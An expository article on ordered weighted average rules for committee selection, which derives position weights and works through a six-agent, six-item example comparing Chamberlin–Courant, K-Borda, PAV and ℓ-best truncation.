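# Ordered weighted averages in committee selection, and the effect of counting only each agent's best items

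## Choosing a committee from rankings or scores

Committee selection, or multiwinner voting, is the problem of choosing a fixed number of items for a group to share, given what each member thinks of the available items. Electing a parliament is a familiar example. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, list many others, including siting public facilities, diversifying web search results and choosing the validators of a blockchain.

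People in these settings have opinions about single items, but the group has to choose a set, so it needs a way to measure how much a set is worth to someone who likes only some of its members. It can add up the value of everything the person likes in the set, or count only the person's favourite member. An ordered weighted average, or OWA, allows both of these options and others in between. It gives each chosen item a weight that depends on where the person ranks it among the chosen items, so a rule can count, for example, only a person's best two. Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014) proposed this family of rules in *Finding a Collective Set of Items*. The weights affect both which set wins and whether a computer can find that set in a reasonable time.

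### Films for an aircraft

Suppose an airline is choosing K films for its entertainment system from a catalogue of m films. Its n passengers are the agents, the films are the items, and the K chosen films form the committee. In a parliamentary election, the agents are voters, the items are candidates, and the committee is the parliament.

The best committee depends on how the passengers use it. On a short flight each passenger watches one film, presumably her favourite of those on board, so the other K − 1 don't matter to her. On a very long flight she may watch them all. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) contrasts the airline with a university department that draws up a shortlist for a job. The department should normally invite both of two similar applicants or neither, but the airline should carry at most one of two similar films, because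 one is enough for the passengers who like either, and the free place can go to a film for somebody else. In a parliament, each member should also represent roughly the same number of voters, whereas it doesn't matter if most passengers watch the same film.

In the model, each agent i has a nonnegative intrinsic utility u(i, a) for each item a, which measures how much i values a regardless of what else the group chooses. Agents rarely report these numbers, so voting rules usually derive them from simpler ballots.

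If the agents rank the items, the standard conversion is to Borda utilities. The item in position p of an agent's ranking gets m − p points, which is the number of items ranked below it. With six items, an agent's utilities are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gap between first and second place is always the same as the gap between fifth and sixth, however strongly the agent prefers one item to the next. In *Multiwinner Voting*, Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017) apply Borda utilities to airline passengers choosing films and concede that this is "a very idealized assumption", since no passenger can have an opinion about every film in the catalogue.

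If the agents only mark the items they approve of, each approved item has utility 1 and every other item has utility 0. Lackner and Skowron point out that approving takes much less effort than ranking. But the ballot omits the order of the approved items, and it gives a 0 both to a film that a passenger is neutral about and to one that the passenger is actively against.

### Six agents and six items

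Skowron and colleagues illustrate their model with a small profile, or collection of ballots, in which six agents rank six items. Three agents share one ranking, two share another, and the sixth has its own. The table gives each ranking and its Borda utilities.

| Agents | Ranking, best first | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | a1, a2, a3, a5, a6, a4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
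| 2 agents | a6, a1, a4, a3, a5, a2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 agent | a5, a4, a2, a3, a6, a1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total, all six agents | | 23 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Suppose the group wants three items. If every agent uses all three, a committee's value is the sum of its items' totals in the bottom row, and the best committee is {a1, a2, a3} with 23 + 15 + 15 = 53 points. This is the K-Borda rule, which elects the K items with the highest Borda totals.

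Now suppose each agent counts only the best of the three. The committee {a1, a5, a6} contains every agent's first choice, so each of the six agents gets 5 points and the total is 30, the maximum possible. Choosing the committee with the highest total under this scoring is the Chamberlin–Courant rule. *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* (Chamberlin and Courant, 1983) introduced it as a variant of the Borda rule that elects a maximally representative body, based on the idea that each voter has one representative in the assembly.

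The two rules choose committees that differ in two of their three items, though neither committee scores badly under the other rule. When only each agent's favourite item in the committee counts, {a1, a2, a3} scores 26 out of a possible 30. Two of the four missing points come from the one agent whose preferences no one else shares, and whose best item in this committee is a2. When all three items count, {a1, a5, a6} scores 50, compared with 53 for {a1, a2, a3}.

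The result also depends on the form of the ballot. Suppose the same six agents each approve their top two items. Then a1 has five approvals, a2 has three, a6 has two, a4 and a5 have one each, and a3 has none. The three most approved items are a1, a2 and a6. Item a3, which won a place under Borda, now comes last because every agent ranks it third or fourth, which earns Borda points but no approvals. If each agent approves three items instead, a3 gets three approvals and ties for the last place on the committee with a4, the item with the lowest Borda total.

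### What the model assumes

Skowron and colleagues assume that preferences are separable, meaning that the intrinsic utility of an item does not depend on which other items the group chooses. A passenger who values a film at 5 values it at 5 whether or not its sequel is also chosen. Lackner and Skowron give examples of what this excludes, such as a voter who thinks that certain candidates would work particularly well together, or that two of them should never sit on the same committee. The assumption also distinguishes the model from combinatorial auctions, where bidders put prices on whole bundles of goods. With separable preferences, a passenger needs only 100 numbers to evaluate all of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose 10 films from 100.

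Separability still allows the amount an item adds to an agent's total to depend on the other items selected. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a1 adds 4 points for each of the two agents in the middle row of the table if it is the only item on board, but nothing once a6 is there. However, the other items matter only through the agent's ranking. If a passenger values two comedies and a documentary at 5 each, any of these rules gives the two comedies the same total for her as one comedy and the documentary. The model therefore cannot represent a passenger who would get bored with the second comedy.

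The model also requires that utilities be comparable between agents, so that one point for one passenger means as much as one point for another. This is contentious. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning, and that we can only say that a single person prefers one thing to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, adding up utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero. If one agent's utilities all rise by 10, every three-item committee gains the same amount from that agent, and the order of the committees stays the same. If one agent's utilities are all ten times as large, the result can change completely. Multiplying the lone agent's row in the table by ten leaves every agent's ranking unchanged, but the item totals become 23, 42, 33, 46, 58 and 23, and the K-Borda committee becomes {a2, a4, a5}, which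 is that agent's own top three.

The general version of Skowron and colleagues' model allows some agents to care a great deal about the outcome and others hardly at all. Borda utilities rule this out because every agent assigns the same set of points. Approval utilities give every approval the same value, but an agent who approves many items still assigns more in total than one who approves few. Another common approach is to scale each agent's utilities so that they sum to 1.

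None of these conventions recovers information missing from the ballots. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) observes that if half the agents prefer a to b and half prefer b to a, rankings alone cannot show which choice would bring more total utility. The survey traces the standard measure of this loss to work by Procaccia and Rosenschein in 2006. The measure, called distortion, is the worst-case ratio between the best possible total utility and the total that a rule achieves from limited ballots. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that without some restriction on the utilities, such as requiring each agent's utilities to sum to 1, rankings carry no significant information about total welfare. The committee with the highest Borda score may therefore give the agents much less total utility than another committee would.

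Somewhat more detailed ballots reduce the distortion. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) let each voter sort the candidates into bands by utility, with the same thresholds for every voter. When each voter's utilities sum to 1, a number of thresholds proportional to log m is enough to keep the distortion below a constant. This result holds for every committee size, whether voters care about their favourite member, their best few or the whole committee.

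Finally, the group's score for a committee is the sum of the agents' scores, however unevenly those are distributed. In the six-agent profile with one place to fill, maximizing the sum elects a1 with 23 points, but the lone agent gets nothing because a1 is that agent's last choice. Maximizing the score of the worst-off agent would instead elect a3, which gives every agent at least 2 points but only 15 in total. Skowron and colleagues set this egalitarian version aside, remarking that it seemed computationally even harder. A compromise between the two rules applies an ordered average to the agents instead of the items.

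### When is a committee hard to find?

With six items and three places there are only 20 committees, which can be checked by hand, but checking 17 trillion committees one by one is impractical. Computer scientists therefore ask whether an algorithm can find the best committee in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For the K-Borda rule, an algorithm can do this by adding up each item's points and taking the K items with the largest totals.

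The Chamberlin–Courant rule offers no such shortcut, because an item's worth depends on what else is in the committee. Finding the winners under this rule is NP-hard. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in all cases unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose proofs it can quickly check. Still, Faliszewski and colleagues note that researchers routinely compute the results of several NP-hard voting rules for elections with 200 candidates and 200 voters.

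When the best committee is hard to compute, one option is to accept a good one instead. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the share of the best possible total utility that it is guaranteed to reach on every input. Elkind and colleagues cite a fast method for the Chamberlin–Courant rule with a ratio of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. On the six-agent profile, this guarantees 19 of the 30 available points, and the method may well do better.

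Such ratios need care because they depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set, although the choice of best committee does not. Adding 100 to every number in the table raises the best Chamberlin–Courant score from 30 to 630, and even the worst committee then scores at least 600. Every committee is therefore within 5 per cent of the optimum, but none serves the agents any better than before.

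A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, gives a stronger guarantee. For any chosen tolerance, such as a 1 per cent shortfall from the optimum, it provides a polynomial-time algorithm that stays within that tolerance. The running time may rise steeply as the tolerance shrinks.

Whether an approximate winner is acceptable depends on the stakes. Skowron and colleagues see no difficulty when the task is choosing films for a plane. In a political election, they doubt that an approximation can merely stand in for another rule, and suggest adopting the approximation algorithm itself as the official rule. The question is not yet pressing for national parliaments. Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, find that national elections use hardly any multiwinner rules based on rankings, apart from the single transferable vote, the single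 non-transferable vote and a few marginal instances of K-Borda.

The other way to get around hardness is to look for a quantity that is small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, with respect to such a quantity if an algorithm solves it exactly in time that is polynomial in the input size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on that quantity. For example, a factor of 2 to the power n is about a million for 20 agents, which a computer can manage even with thousands of films in the catalogue. Trying every committee is not an FPT algorithm with respect to K, because the number of committees grows roughly like m to the power K, and the exponent of m must not depend on K. *Parameterized Algorithms for Finding a Collective Set of Items* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) takes the number of agents as the small quantity and gives FPT algorithms for many of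 the OWA rules. These algorithms are better suited to a jury of a dozen people with a long list of items than to an airline with many passengers.

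## How an ordered weighted average works

Yager (1988) introduced the ordered weighted average in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* as a way to combine an option's scores on many criteria into one overall score. The operator can return the lowest score, for when an option must satisfy every criterion, the highest, for when satisfying one is enough, or a value in between. Emrouznejad and Marra (2014), in *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014*, found 537 publications on the subject, with Yager's paper the most cited. In committee selection, the chosen items take the place of the criteria, and the operator combines an agent's utilities for the K items into one value for the whole committee.

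### Sort, weight, add

Suppose a plane carries five films, A to E, and a passenger values them at 4, 10, 1, 7 and 3. Let the position weights be 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the values from highest to lowest: 10, 7, 4, 3, 1.
2. Multiply each value by the weight of its position: 5, 1.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1.
3. Add the products: 7.2.

In symbols, if x(1) ≥ x(2) ≥ ... ≥ x(K) are the sorted values, the result is α1·x(1) + α2·x(2) + ... + αK·x(K).

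An ordinary weighted average does not sort the values, so each weight belongs to a particular input. If film A has the weight 0.5, B has 0.2 and the others have 0.1 each, the passenger's weighted average is 5.1. If she changes her mind and values A at 10 and B at 4, it rises to 6.9. The ordered average stays at 7.2 because swapping the values of A and B leaves the sorted list unchanged.

Llamazares (2014), in *Constructing Choquet integral-based operators that generalize weighted means and OWA operators*, explains the difference with sensors that all measure the same quantity. If some sensors are more precise than others, an ordinary weighted average can give their readings more weight. If any sensor might be faulty, it makes more sense to use an ordered average that ignores the highest and lowest readings, whichever sensors they come from. Some problems call for both kinds of weighting,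 and Llamazares constructs operators that combine them. In an election, weights attached to named candidates would favour some of them before anyone had voted. Position weights apply to all candidates alike, and each voter's preferences determine which candidate gets which weight.

Because items are sorted by value before they are weighted, an item's weight depends on which other items are selected. Suppose the airline replaces film C, which the passenger values at 1, with a film she values at 8. The new film takes second position and pushes the films worth 7, 4 and 3 down to third, fourth and fifth. Her total rises by only 0.8, from 7.2 to 8.0, although she values the new film 7 points more than the old one. With equal weights, the order of the films would not affect her total.

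Papers differ in the direction they sort the values. *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Arising from Multicriteria Decision Making Problems*, by Fodor, Marichal and Roubens, sorts them from lowest to highest, so its weight vectors run in the opposite direction.

### A catalogue of weights

Skowron and colleagues list the weight families that matter most for choosing committees. The table applies them, along with the mean, to the passenger's five values. The weights in some vectors sum to more than 1, so the fourth column shows each result divided by the sum of its weights, to put the results on the same scale. The last column gives the orness, which measures how strongly the weights favour the best-liked items.

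| Family | Weights for K = 5 | Result | Result ÷ sum of weights | Orness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ-th largest, ℓ = 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.75 |
| ℓ-best, ℓ = 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.875 |
| Arithmetic progression | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 97 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
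| Geometric progression | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 239 | 7.71 | 0.79 |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 15.78 | 6.91 | 0.70 |
| Hurwicz, λ = 0.6 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.6 |

Arithmetic weights fall by the same amount b from each position to the next, until they reach a in the last position. Geometric weights fall by the same factor, which is 2 in the table. Hurwicz weights put λ on the best item, 1 − λ on the worst, and zero on the rest. When K is even, the median splits its weight equally between the two middle positions.

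Most of these vectors are nonincreasing. The exceptions are the minimum, the median, the ℓ-th largest value for any ℓ above 1, and the Hurwicz weights for any λ below 1. Skowron and colleagues consider it natural for better-liked items to count for more, but they include the exceptions because they suit some situations.

### What every such average has in common

The operator is symmetric, meaning that the order of the inputs does not affect the result, because it sorts them first. If no weight is negative, the operator is also monotone, so the result never falls when one value rises and the others stay the same. If the weights also sum to 1, the result lies between the smallest and largest values, and K equal values give that same value. If the weights do not sum to 1, the result can lie outside that range, as in the ℓ-best row of the table, where the result is 17 points although no film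 is worth more than 10.

Fodor and colleagues showed that an operator must be an ordered weighted average if it is symmetric and monotone, returns the common value of equal inputs, and is additive for lists that put the items in the same order. Every ordered weighted average has these properties. To see what the last one means, suppose the passenger scores each film for its story and again for its photography, and both lists put the films in the same order. Adding each film's two scores and taking the ordered average of the totals gives the same number as taking the ordered average of each list and adding the results. This can fail if the lists order the films differently. If two films score 1 and 0 for story but 0 and 1 for photography, each list has a maximum of 1, so the maxima add up to 2, but the combined scores are 1 and 1, whose maximum is 1.

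If we replace several values in a list with their own mean, the mean of the whole list stays the same, but most ordered averages lack this property. For example, the median of 10, 7, 4, 3 and 1 is 4. If we replace the top three values with their own median, 7, the list becomes 7, 7, 7, 3 and 1, and its median is 7. We therefore cannot in general summarise part of a committee in one number and ignore the individual items.

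Yager's definition requires the weights to sum to 1. Skowron and colleagues drop this requirement. They can do so because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number c multiplies every agent's value for every committee by c, and therefore every committee's total too, so the ranking of committees stays the same. The weights (1, 1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) therefore give the same voting rule, and "the sum of the best two" is the same rule as "the mean of the best two".

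Adding a constant to all the weights can change the outcome, because it reduces the relative differences between positions. If the weights form an arithmetic progression with last weight a and step b, the ratio of a to b matters unless a is 0. Skowron and colleagues make a small slip when they write that b has no effect on the outcome. The six agents from the table of Borda utilities above, with three places to fill, provide a counterexample. With a = 10 and b = 1, the weights are 12, 11 and 10, and the best committee is {a1, a2, a3}, the same as under K-Borda. With a = 10 and b = 10, the weights are 30, 20 and 10, and the best committee is {a1, a2, a6}.

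### Orness

Yager measured how close an operator comes to the maximum, the "or" of his strict and lenient judges. For weights that sum to 1, the orness is

orness(α) = [(K − 1)α1 + (K − 2)α2 + ... + 1·αK−1 + 0·αK] / (K − 1).

The weight in position i counts in proportion to K − i, the number of positions below it. The maximum has orness 1 because all its weight is in position 1, and the minimum has orness 0 because all its weight is in position K. For the mean, each αi is 1/K, so the bracket is the average of the numbers from 0 to K − 1, which is (K − 1)/2, and the orness is 1/2. Orness is also the result of applying the operator to K values spaced evenly from 1 down to 0.

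To find the orness of ℓ-best truncation, we first divide its ℓ ones by ℓ, so that the weights sum to 1. The bracket is then the average of K − 1, K − 2, ..., K − ℓ. These numbers are evenly spaced, so their average is halfway between the largest and the smallest, at (2K − ℓ − 1)/2. Dividing by K − 1 gives

orness(ℓ-best) = (2K − ℓ − 1) / (2(K − 1)).

The orness is 1 when ℓ = 1, which gives the maximum, and falls in equal steps to 1/2 when ℓ = K, which gives the mean. In a committee of ten, each further item that counts lowers the orness by 1/18, so counting the best three gives 16/18, or about 0.89. No nonincreasing weight vector, truncated or not, has an orness below 1/2, because shifting weight from equal shares towards better positions can only raise the orness.

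Orness is a useful label for a weight vector, but it isn't enough to determine the winning committee, because quite different operators can have the same orness. The mean, the median and the Hurwicz weights with λ = 1/2 all have an orness of 1/2, but on the passenger's films they give 5, 4 and 5.5. Jin, Kalina and Qian, in *Fuzzy Orness Measure and New Orness Axioms*, give another example. The weights (0.25, 0, 0, 0.75) and (0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5) both have orness 0.25, although the first ignores the two middle values and the second gives them nearly half the weight. They propose a second measure that distinguishes this pair.

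### Where the weights come from

Skowron and colleagues derive the weights from a description of how people will use the items, because it is hard to say in the abstract whether a third-best film should count for a half or a third as much as the best one. In most of their cases, the weight of a position is the probability that the agent uses the item in that position.

**Items that may be unavailable.** A library subscribes to K journals, and a reader takes her favourite among those that nobody else has borrowed. Suppose each journal is on the shelf with probability p, independently of the others. The reader takes her i-th favourite if it is there and the i − 1 journals she prefers are all out, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^(i−1). Her expected utility is the ordered weighted average with these probabilities as weights, which form a geometric progression with ratio 1 − p. With p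 = 0.8, the weights begin 0.8, 0.16, 0.032. They sum to slightly less than 1 because there is a small chance that every journal is out and the reader gets nothing.

When p is close to 1, nearly all the weight is on the favourite, and the rule is almost Chamberlin–Courant. As p approaches 0, the weights become almost equal, which with Borda utilities gives almost K-Borda. In the six-agent profile with three places, the Chamberlin–Courant committee {a1, a5, a6} is best for p above about 0.62, and the K-Borda committee {a1, a2, a3} is best for p below about 0.12. Between these values, the best committee is {a1, a2, a6}, which neither rule chooses. So when items are unreliable, there is reason to include second choices that agents like, even if each agent will use only one item.

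**An uncertain number of items.** A passenger may fall asleep before she has watched all K films. Suppose she watches her favourites first, and every number of films from 0 to K is equally likely. She watches her i-th favourite if she watches at least i films, which is the case for K − i + 1 of the K + 1 possible numbers, so the probability is (K − i + 1)/(K + 1). Dropping the common denominator leaves the weights K, K − 1, ..., 1, an arithmetic progression.

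The same reasoning works for any distribution of the number of films she watches, with the weight αi equal to the probability that she watches at least i. If she always watches exactly ℓ films, the weights are ℓ ones followed by zeros, which is ℓ-best truncation. Harmonic weights fit a passenger who has a one-in-two chance of stopping after one film, a one-in-six chance of stopping after two, and so on. These weights are always nonincreasing, since the chance of reaching a position can't increase further down the list. This model assumes that the number of films she watches doesn't depend on how good they are, so it doesn't fit a passenger who keeps watching because the selection is excellent.

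**A threshold of acceptability.** Another model has the agent use every item that is good enough. Suppose her values for the K items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she uses those worth at least θ. Each item passes with probability 1 − θ, so the number that pass has a binomial distribution. She uses her i-th favourite if at least i items pass, which gives the weight

αi = Σ C(K, j)(1 − θ)^j θ^(K−j), summed over j from i to K,

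where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from K. With five films and θ = 0.8, the weights are about 0.67, 0.26, 0.06, 0.007 and 0.0003, so a passenger this choosy will seldom get beyond two films. Skowron and colleagues print the formula with i in place of j inside the sum, which cannot be right. For K = 3 and θ = 1/2 the printed version gives the favourite item a weight of 9/8, more than any probability can be. The correct weights are 7/8, 4/8 and 1/8.

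The threshold model also has a tension that no correction to the formula removes. It derives the weights from random values, but the rule applies them to the agents' actual utilities. An organiser who knew those utilities and the threshold would know which items each agent was going to use, and could add up the utilities that meet the threshold. The binomial weights make most sense as a rough guess about how many items people use when their thresholds cannot be inferred from the numbers on the ballot.

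Sometimes the group chooses K items and a later procedure assigns one of them to each agent, who doesn't know in advance which one she will get. If she knows that she is equally likely to get any of her top ℓ items, each of those positions has weight 1/ℓ, which is again ℓ-best truncation. If she is equally likely to get any of the K items, she should use the mean.

An agent who knows nothing about the procedure has no probabilities for the outcomes, so Skowron and colleagues use the classical criteria for decisions under ignorance. Wald's pessimistic criterion counts only the worst outcome, which gives the minimum. It suits someone who fears that her family will make her watch the worst film on board. The Hurwicz criterion combines the best and worst outcomes. If the procedure guarantees the agent one of her best i items, the worst she can get is the i-th best, so Wald's criterion gives the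 i-th largest value instead of the minimum.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives an example in which the choice of criterion changes which stock an investor prefers. Four stocks have payoffs in three economic scenarios of (37, 25, 23) for A, (49, 70, 2) for B, (4, 96, 1) for C and (22, 76, 25) for D. The minimum favours A, the maximum favours C, and both the mean and the Hurwicz weights with λ = 1/2 favour D. Denœux also describes an argument by Arrow and Hurwicz against the mean. If the investor splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, its payoffs are counted twice and B now has the highest mean, so an irrelevant distinction changes the decision. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, under some regularity conditions, a criterion that is unaffected by such splitting and meets three other requirements can depend only on the best and worst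 outcomes.

This supports Hurwicz weights for an agent in complete ignorance, but it seems less compelling for committees than for investments. An investor's list of scenarios depends partly on how the scenarios are described, whereas the K chosen items already form a natural list of what the agent might receive. It is also odd that, in a committee of ten, Hurwicz weights give zero weight to eight of an agent's ten items.

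Someone who has a degree of optimism in mind but no particular story can choose weights by a method that Yager proposed. Among all weight vectors whose orness equals that degree of optimism, it selects the one with the greatest entropy, roughly the one that spreads the weight most evenly. For three items and an optimism of 0.7, Denœux reports the weights 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154. Each is about 1.9 times the next, so they form a geometric progression, as in the library example. For an optimism of 0.5, the method gives the mean.

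### The OWA-Winner problem

With the weights settled, the group's task is an optimisation problem that Skowron and colleagues call OWA-Winner. The input consists of n agents, m items, the intrinsic utility u(i, a) of every item for every agent, the committee size K, and the position weights α1, ..., αK. For a committee W, let xi(1) ≥ ... ≥ xi(K) be agent i's utilities for its members, sorted from highest to lowest. The problem is to find a committee W of K items that maximises

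α1·xi(1) + α2·xi(2) + ... + αK·xi(K), summed over all agents i.

The weight vector has K entries, so a rule that covers every committee size needs a family of vectors, one for each K. The same vector applies to all agents. *More Efforts Towards Fixed-Parameter Approximability of Multiwinner Rules* (2025) relaxes this by letting each agent have their own vector.

In the six-agent profile, the weights (2, 1, 0) count an agent's favourite item in the committee twice, the second-best once and the third not at all. For the committee {a1, a2, a6}, the three agents who share a ranking get 2·5 + 4 = 14 points each. The two agents who rank a6 first also get 14 each, and the remaining agent gets 2·3 + 1 = 7. The total is 77, the highest of any committee.

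To obtain a known voting rule, we choose a weight vector and a way of turning ballots into utilities. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) also separates these choices. Its general rule takes numerical utilities as input, and its version for rankings adds a fixed list of utilities that applies to every voter's ranking. Boratyn and Stolicki define six rules by such pairs, and the table below includes five of them.

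| Rule | Intrinsic utilities | Position weights |
|---|---|---|
| K-Borda | Borda | 1, 1, ..., 1 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Borda | 1, 0, ..., 0 |
| Harmonic Borda | Borda | 1, 1/2, ..., 1/K |
| Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) | Approval | 1, 1/2, ..., 1/K |
| Bloc voting | 1 for the agent's top K items, 0 for the rest | 1, 1, ..., 1 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 1 for the agent's top item, 0 for the rest | 1, 0, ..., 0 |

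K-Borda uses equal weights, so the sorting doesn't matter and adding up each item's points is enough. Chamberlin–Courant gives weight only to the first sorted value.

PAV can also be written as an ordered weighted average, although its usual definition doesn't mention sorting. It gives a committee 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t points from each voter who approves t of its members. Such a voter's sorted utilities are t ones followed by zeros, so applying the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... gives the same score. The same conversion works for every Thiele rule, meaning any approval rule in which a voter who approves t committee members contributes a fixed number f(t). *More Efforts Towards Fixed-Parameter Approximability of Multiwinner Rules* gives the weights as αi = f(i) − f(i − 1), the amount that the i-th approved member adds.

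When each of the six agents approves her top three items, equal weights leave a3 and a4 tied for third place, behind a1 and a2. Under PAV, which uses harmonic weights, a4 wins the place. The three supporters of a3 already have a1 and a2 on the committee, so a3 would be their third approved member and add 1/3 for each of them, or 1 point in all. Each of a4's three supporters has only one approved member so far, so a4 would add 1/2 for each, or 1.5 points. Boratyn and Stolicki work with a variant of PAV in which every voter approves exactly K items, as these agents do, but standard PAV lets voters approve any number.

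## What counts when only the best ℓ items matter

Under ℓ-best truncation, an agent's score for a committee of K items is the sum of her ℓ highest utilities for those items. With Borda utilities, ℓ = 1 gives the Chamberlin–Courant rule and ℓ = K gives K-Borda. Intermediate values suit an agent such as a passenger who has time to watch only two or three of the K films available. Every rule with nonincreasing weights scores a committee by a weighted sum of its ℓ-best scores.

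### Adding one item at a time

Take one of the two agents in the middle row of the six-agent table, who values a1 to a6 at 4, 0, 2, 3, 1 and 5. Let ℓ = 2, and suppose the group adds items to the committee in the order below.

| Item added | Her utility for it | Her second-best utility so far | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| a5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
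| a1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| a6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Her first two items count in full. After that, a new item has to beat her current second-best, and when it does, it pushes that item out of the count, so she gains only the difference. In general, adding item a raises an agent's ℓ-best score by

max(u(a) − her ℓ-th best utility so far, 0),

where the ℓ-th best utility is 0 while the committee has fewer than ℓ items. Her favourite, a6, adds only 2 points here, but would have added 5 if it had come first. The bar never falls as the committee grows, so an item never gains more by arriving later. Skowron and colleagues use this fact to prove that ℓ-best scores are submodular, which matters for greedy selection.

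An item counts for an agent if it is among her ℓ best items in the committee, so its place in her full ranking doesn't by itself determine whether it counts. The agent whose ranking no one else shares puts a6 fifth out of six. When ℓ = 2, a6 still counts for her in the committee {a1, a2, a6}, because she values a1 at 0 and a6 is her second-best item there. The three agents who share a ranking put a3 third. With the same ℓ, a3 counts for them in {a1, a3, a6} but not in {a1, a2, a3}. When ℓ is smaller than K, the group therefore can't give each item a fixed total and pick the K highest, as it can under K-Borda.

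### Three values of ℓ, three winners

With three places to fill, the six-agent profile has a different winner for each value of ℓ.

| Committee | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a5, a6} | **30** | 45 | 50 |
| {a1, a2, a6} | 28 | **49** | 52 |
| {a1, a2, a3} | 26 | 44 | **53** |

For ℓ = 1, {a1, a5, a6} wins because it contains everyone's first choice. Replacing a5 with a2 would help nobody and would lower the lone agent's score from 5 to 3, since her best selected item would then be a2 instead of a5.

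For ℓ = 2, the same replacement raises the group's total score by 4 points. The three agents with a shared ranking now count a second item, and its value to each of them rises from 2 to 4, a gain of 6 points in all. The pair in the middle row already have their two favourites, a6 and a1, so their scores don't change. The lone agent's score falls from 6 to 4. The winner is {a1, a2, a6} with 49 points, one more than {a1, a2, a4}.

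When ℓ rises to 3, replacing a6 with a3 increases the group's total by 1 point. The three agents gain 2 points each, because their third item is now worth 3 instead of 1. The pair lose their first choice and drop from 9 points to 6 each, which cancels that gain. The extra point comes from the lone agent, who values a3 at 2 and a6 at 1. At ℓ = 2, the same replacement would have reduced the total by 5 points, because only a1 and a2 would have counted for the three agents, so they would have gained nothing.

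### Building other rules from ℓ-best scores

Let T(ℓ) be an agent's ℓ-best score for a committee, x(1) + ... + x(ℓ), where x(1) ≥ ... ≥ x(K) are her sorted utilities. For any position weights α1, ..., αK, and with αK+1 = 0,

α1·x(1) + ... + αK·x(K) = Σ (αℓ − αℓ+1)·T(ℓ), summed over ℓ from 1 to K.

To see why, collect the terms on the right that contain x(i). This value is part of T(ℓ) whenever ℓ is at least i, so its total coefficient is

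(αi − αi+1) + (αi+1 − αi+2) + ... + (αK − 0).

Everything cancels except αi, the coefficient of x(i) on the left. Summing over the agents gives the same identity for the group's score. If the weights are nonincreasing, every coefficient αℓ − αℓ+1 is nonnegative.

The weights (2, 1, 0) have coefficients 1, 1 and 0, so a committee's score is its 1-best score plus its 2-best score. For {a1, a2, a6} this gives 28 + 49 = 77, the same total as the direct calculation. For {a1, a2, a5} it gives 28 + 45 = 73, but Skowron and colleagues' example mistakenly lists that committee among the runners-up with 75 points.

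The harmonic weights (1, 1/2, 1/3) have coefficients 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The committee {a1, a2, a6} scores 28/2 + 49/6 + 52/3 = 39.5 and wins, slightly ahead of {a1, a5, a6}, which scores about 39.2.

These coefficients are probabilities in the example of the passenger who may fall asleep before the last film. Each weight αi is the chance that she watches at least i films, so αℓ − αℓ+1 is the chance that she watches exactly ℓ. Her expected utility is the average of her ℓ-best scores, weighted by these probabilities.

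*Committee Scoring Rules* (2018) illustrates harmonic weights with a customer who buys the best T-shirt in a shop, the second-best with probability 1/2, the third-best with probability 1/3 and so on, as long as each is good enough. The customer may decide on each shirt separately, and so might buy the first and third but not the second. Ignoring the "good enough" condition, the expected total is the same as for a passenger with harmonic weights, because it depends only on each item's own chance of being used.

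### Comparing committees without fixing the weights

The decomposition lets us compare committees before choosing the weights. If one committee scores at least as high as another for every ℓ, it also does so under all nonincreasing weights. In the six-agent profile, this rules out 17 of the 20 committees. The committee {a1, a5, a6} beats {a1, a4, a6} for every ℓ, and none of the other 16 scores higher than {a1, a2, a6} for any ℓ. The winner is therefore one of the three committees in the table above for any nonincreasing weights that are not all 0. This is why the library example, which varied the probability that a journal is available, produced only those three.

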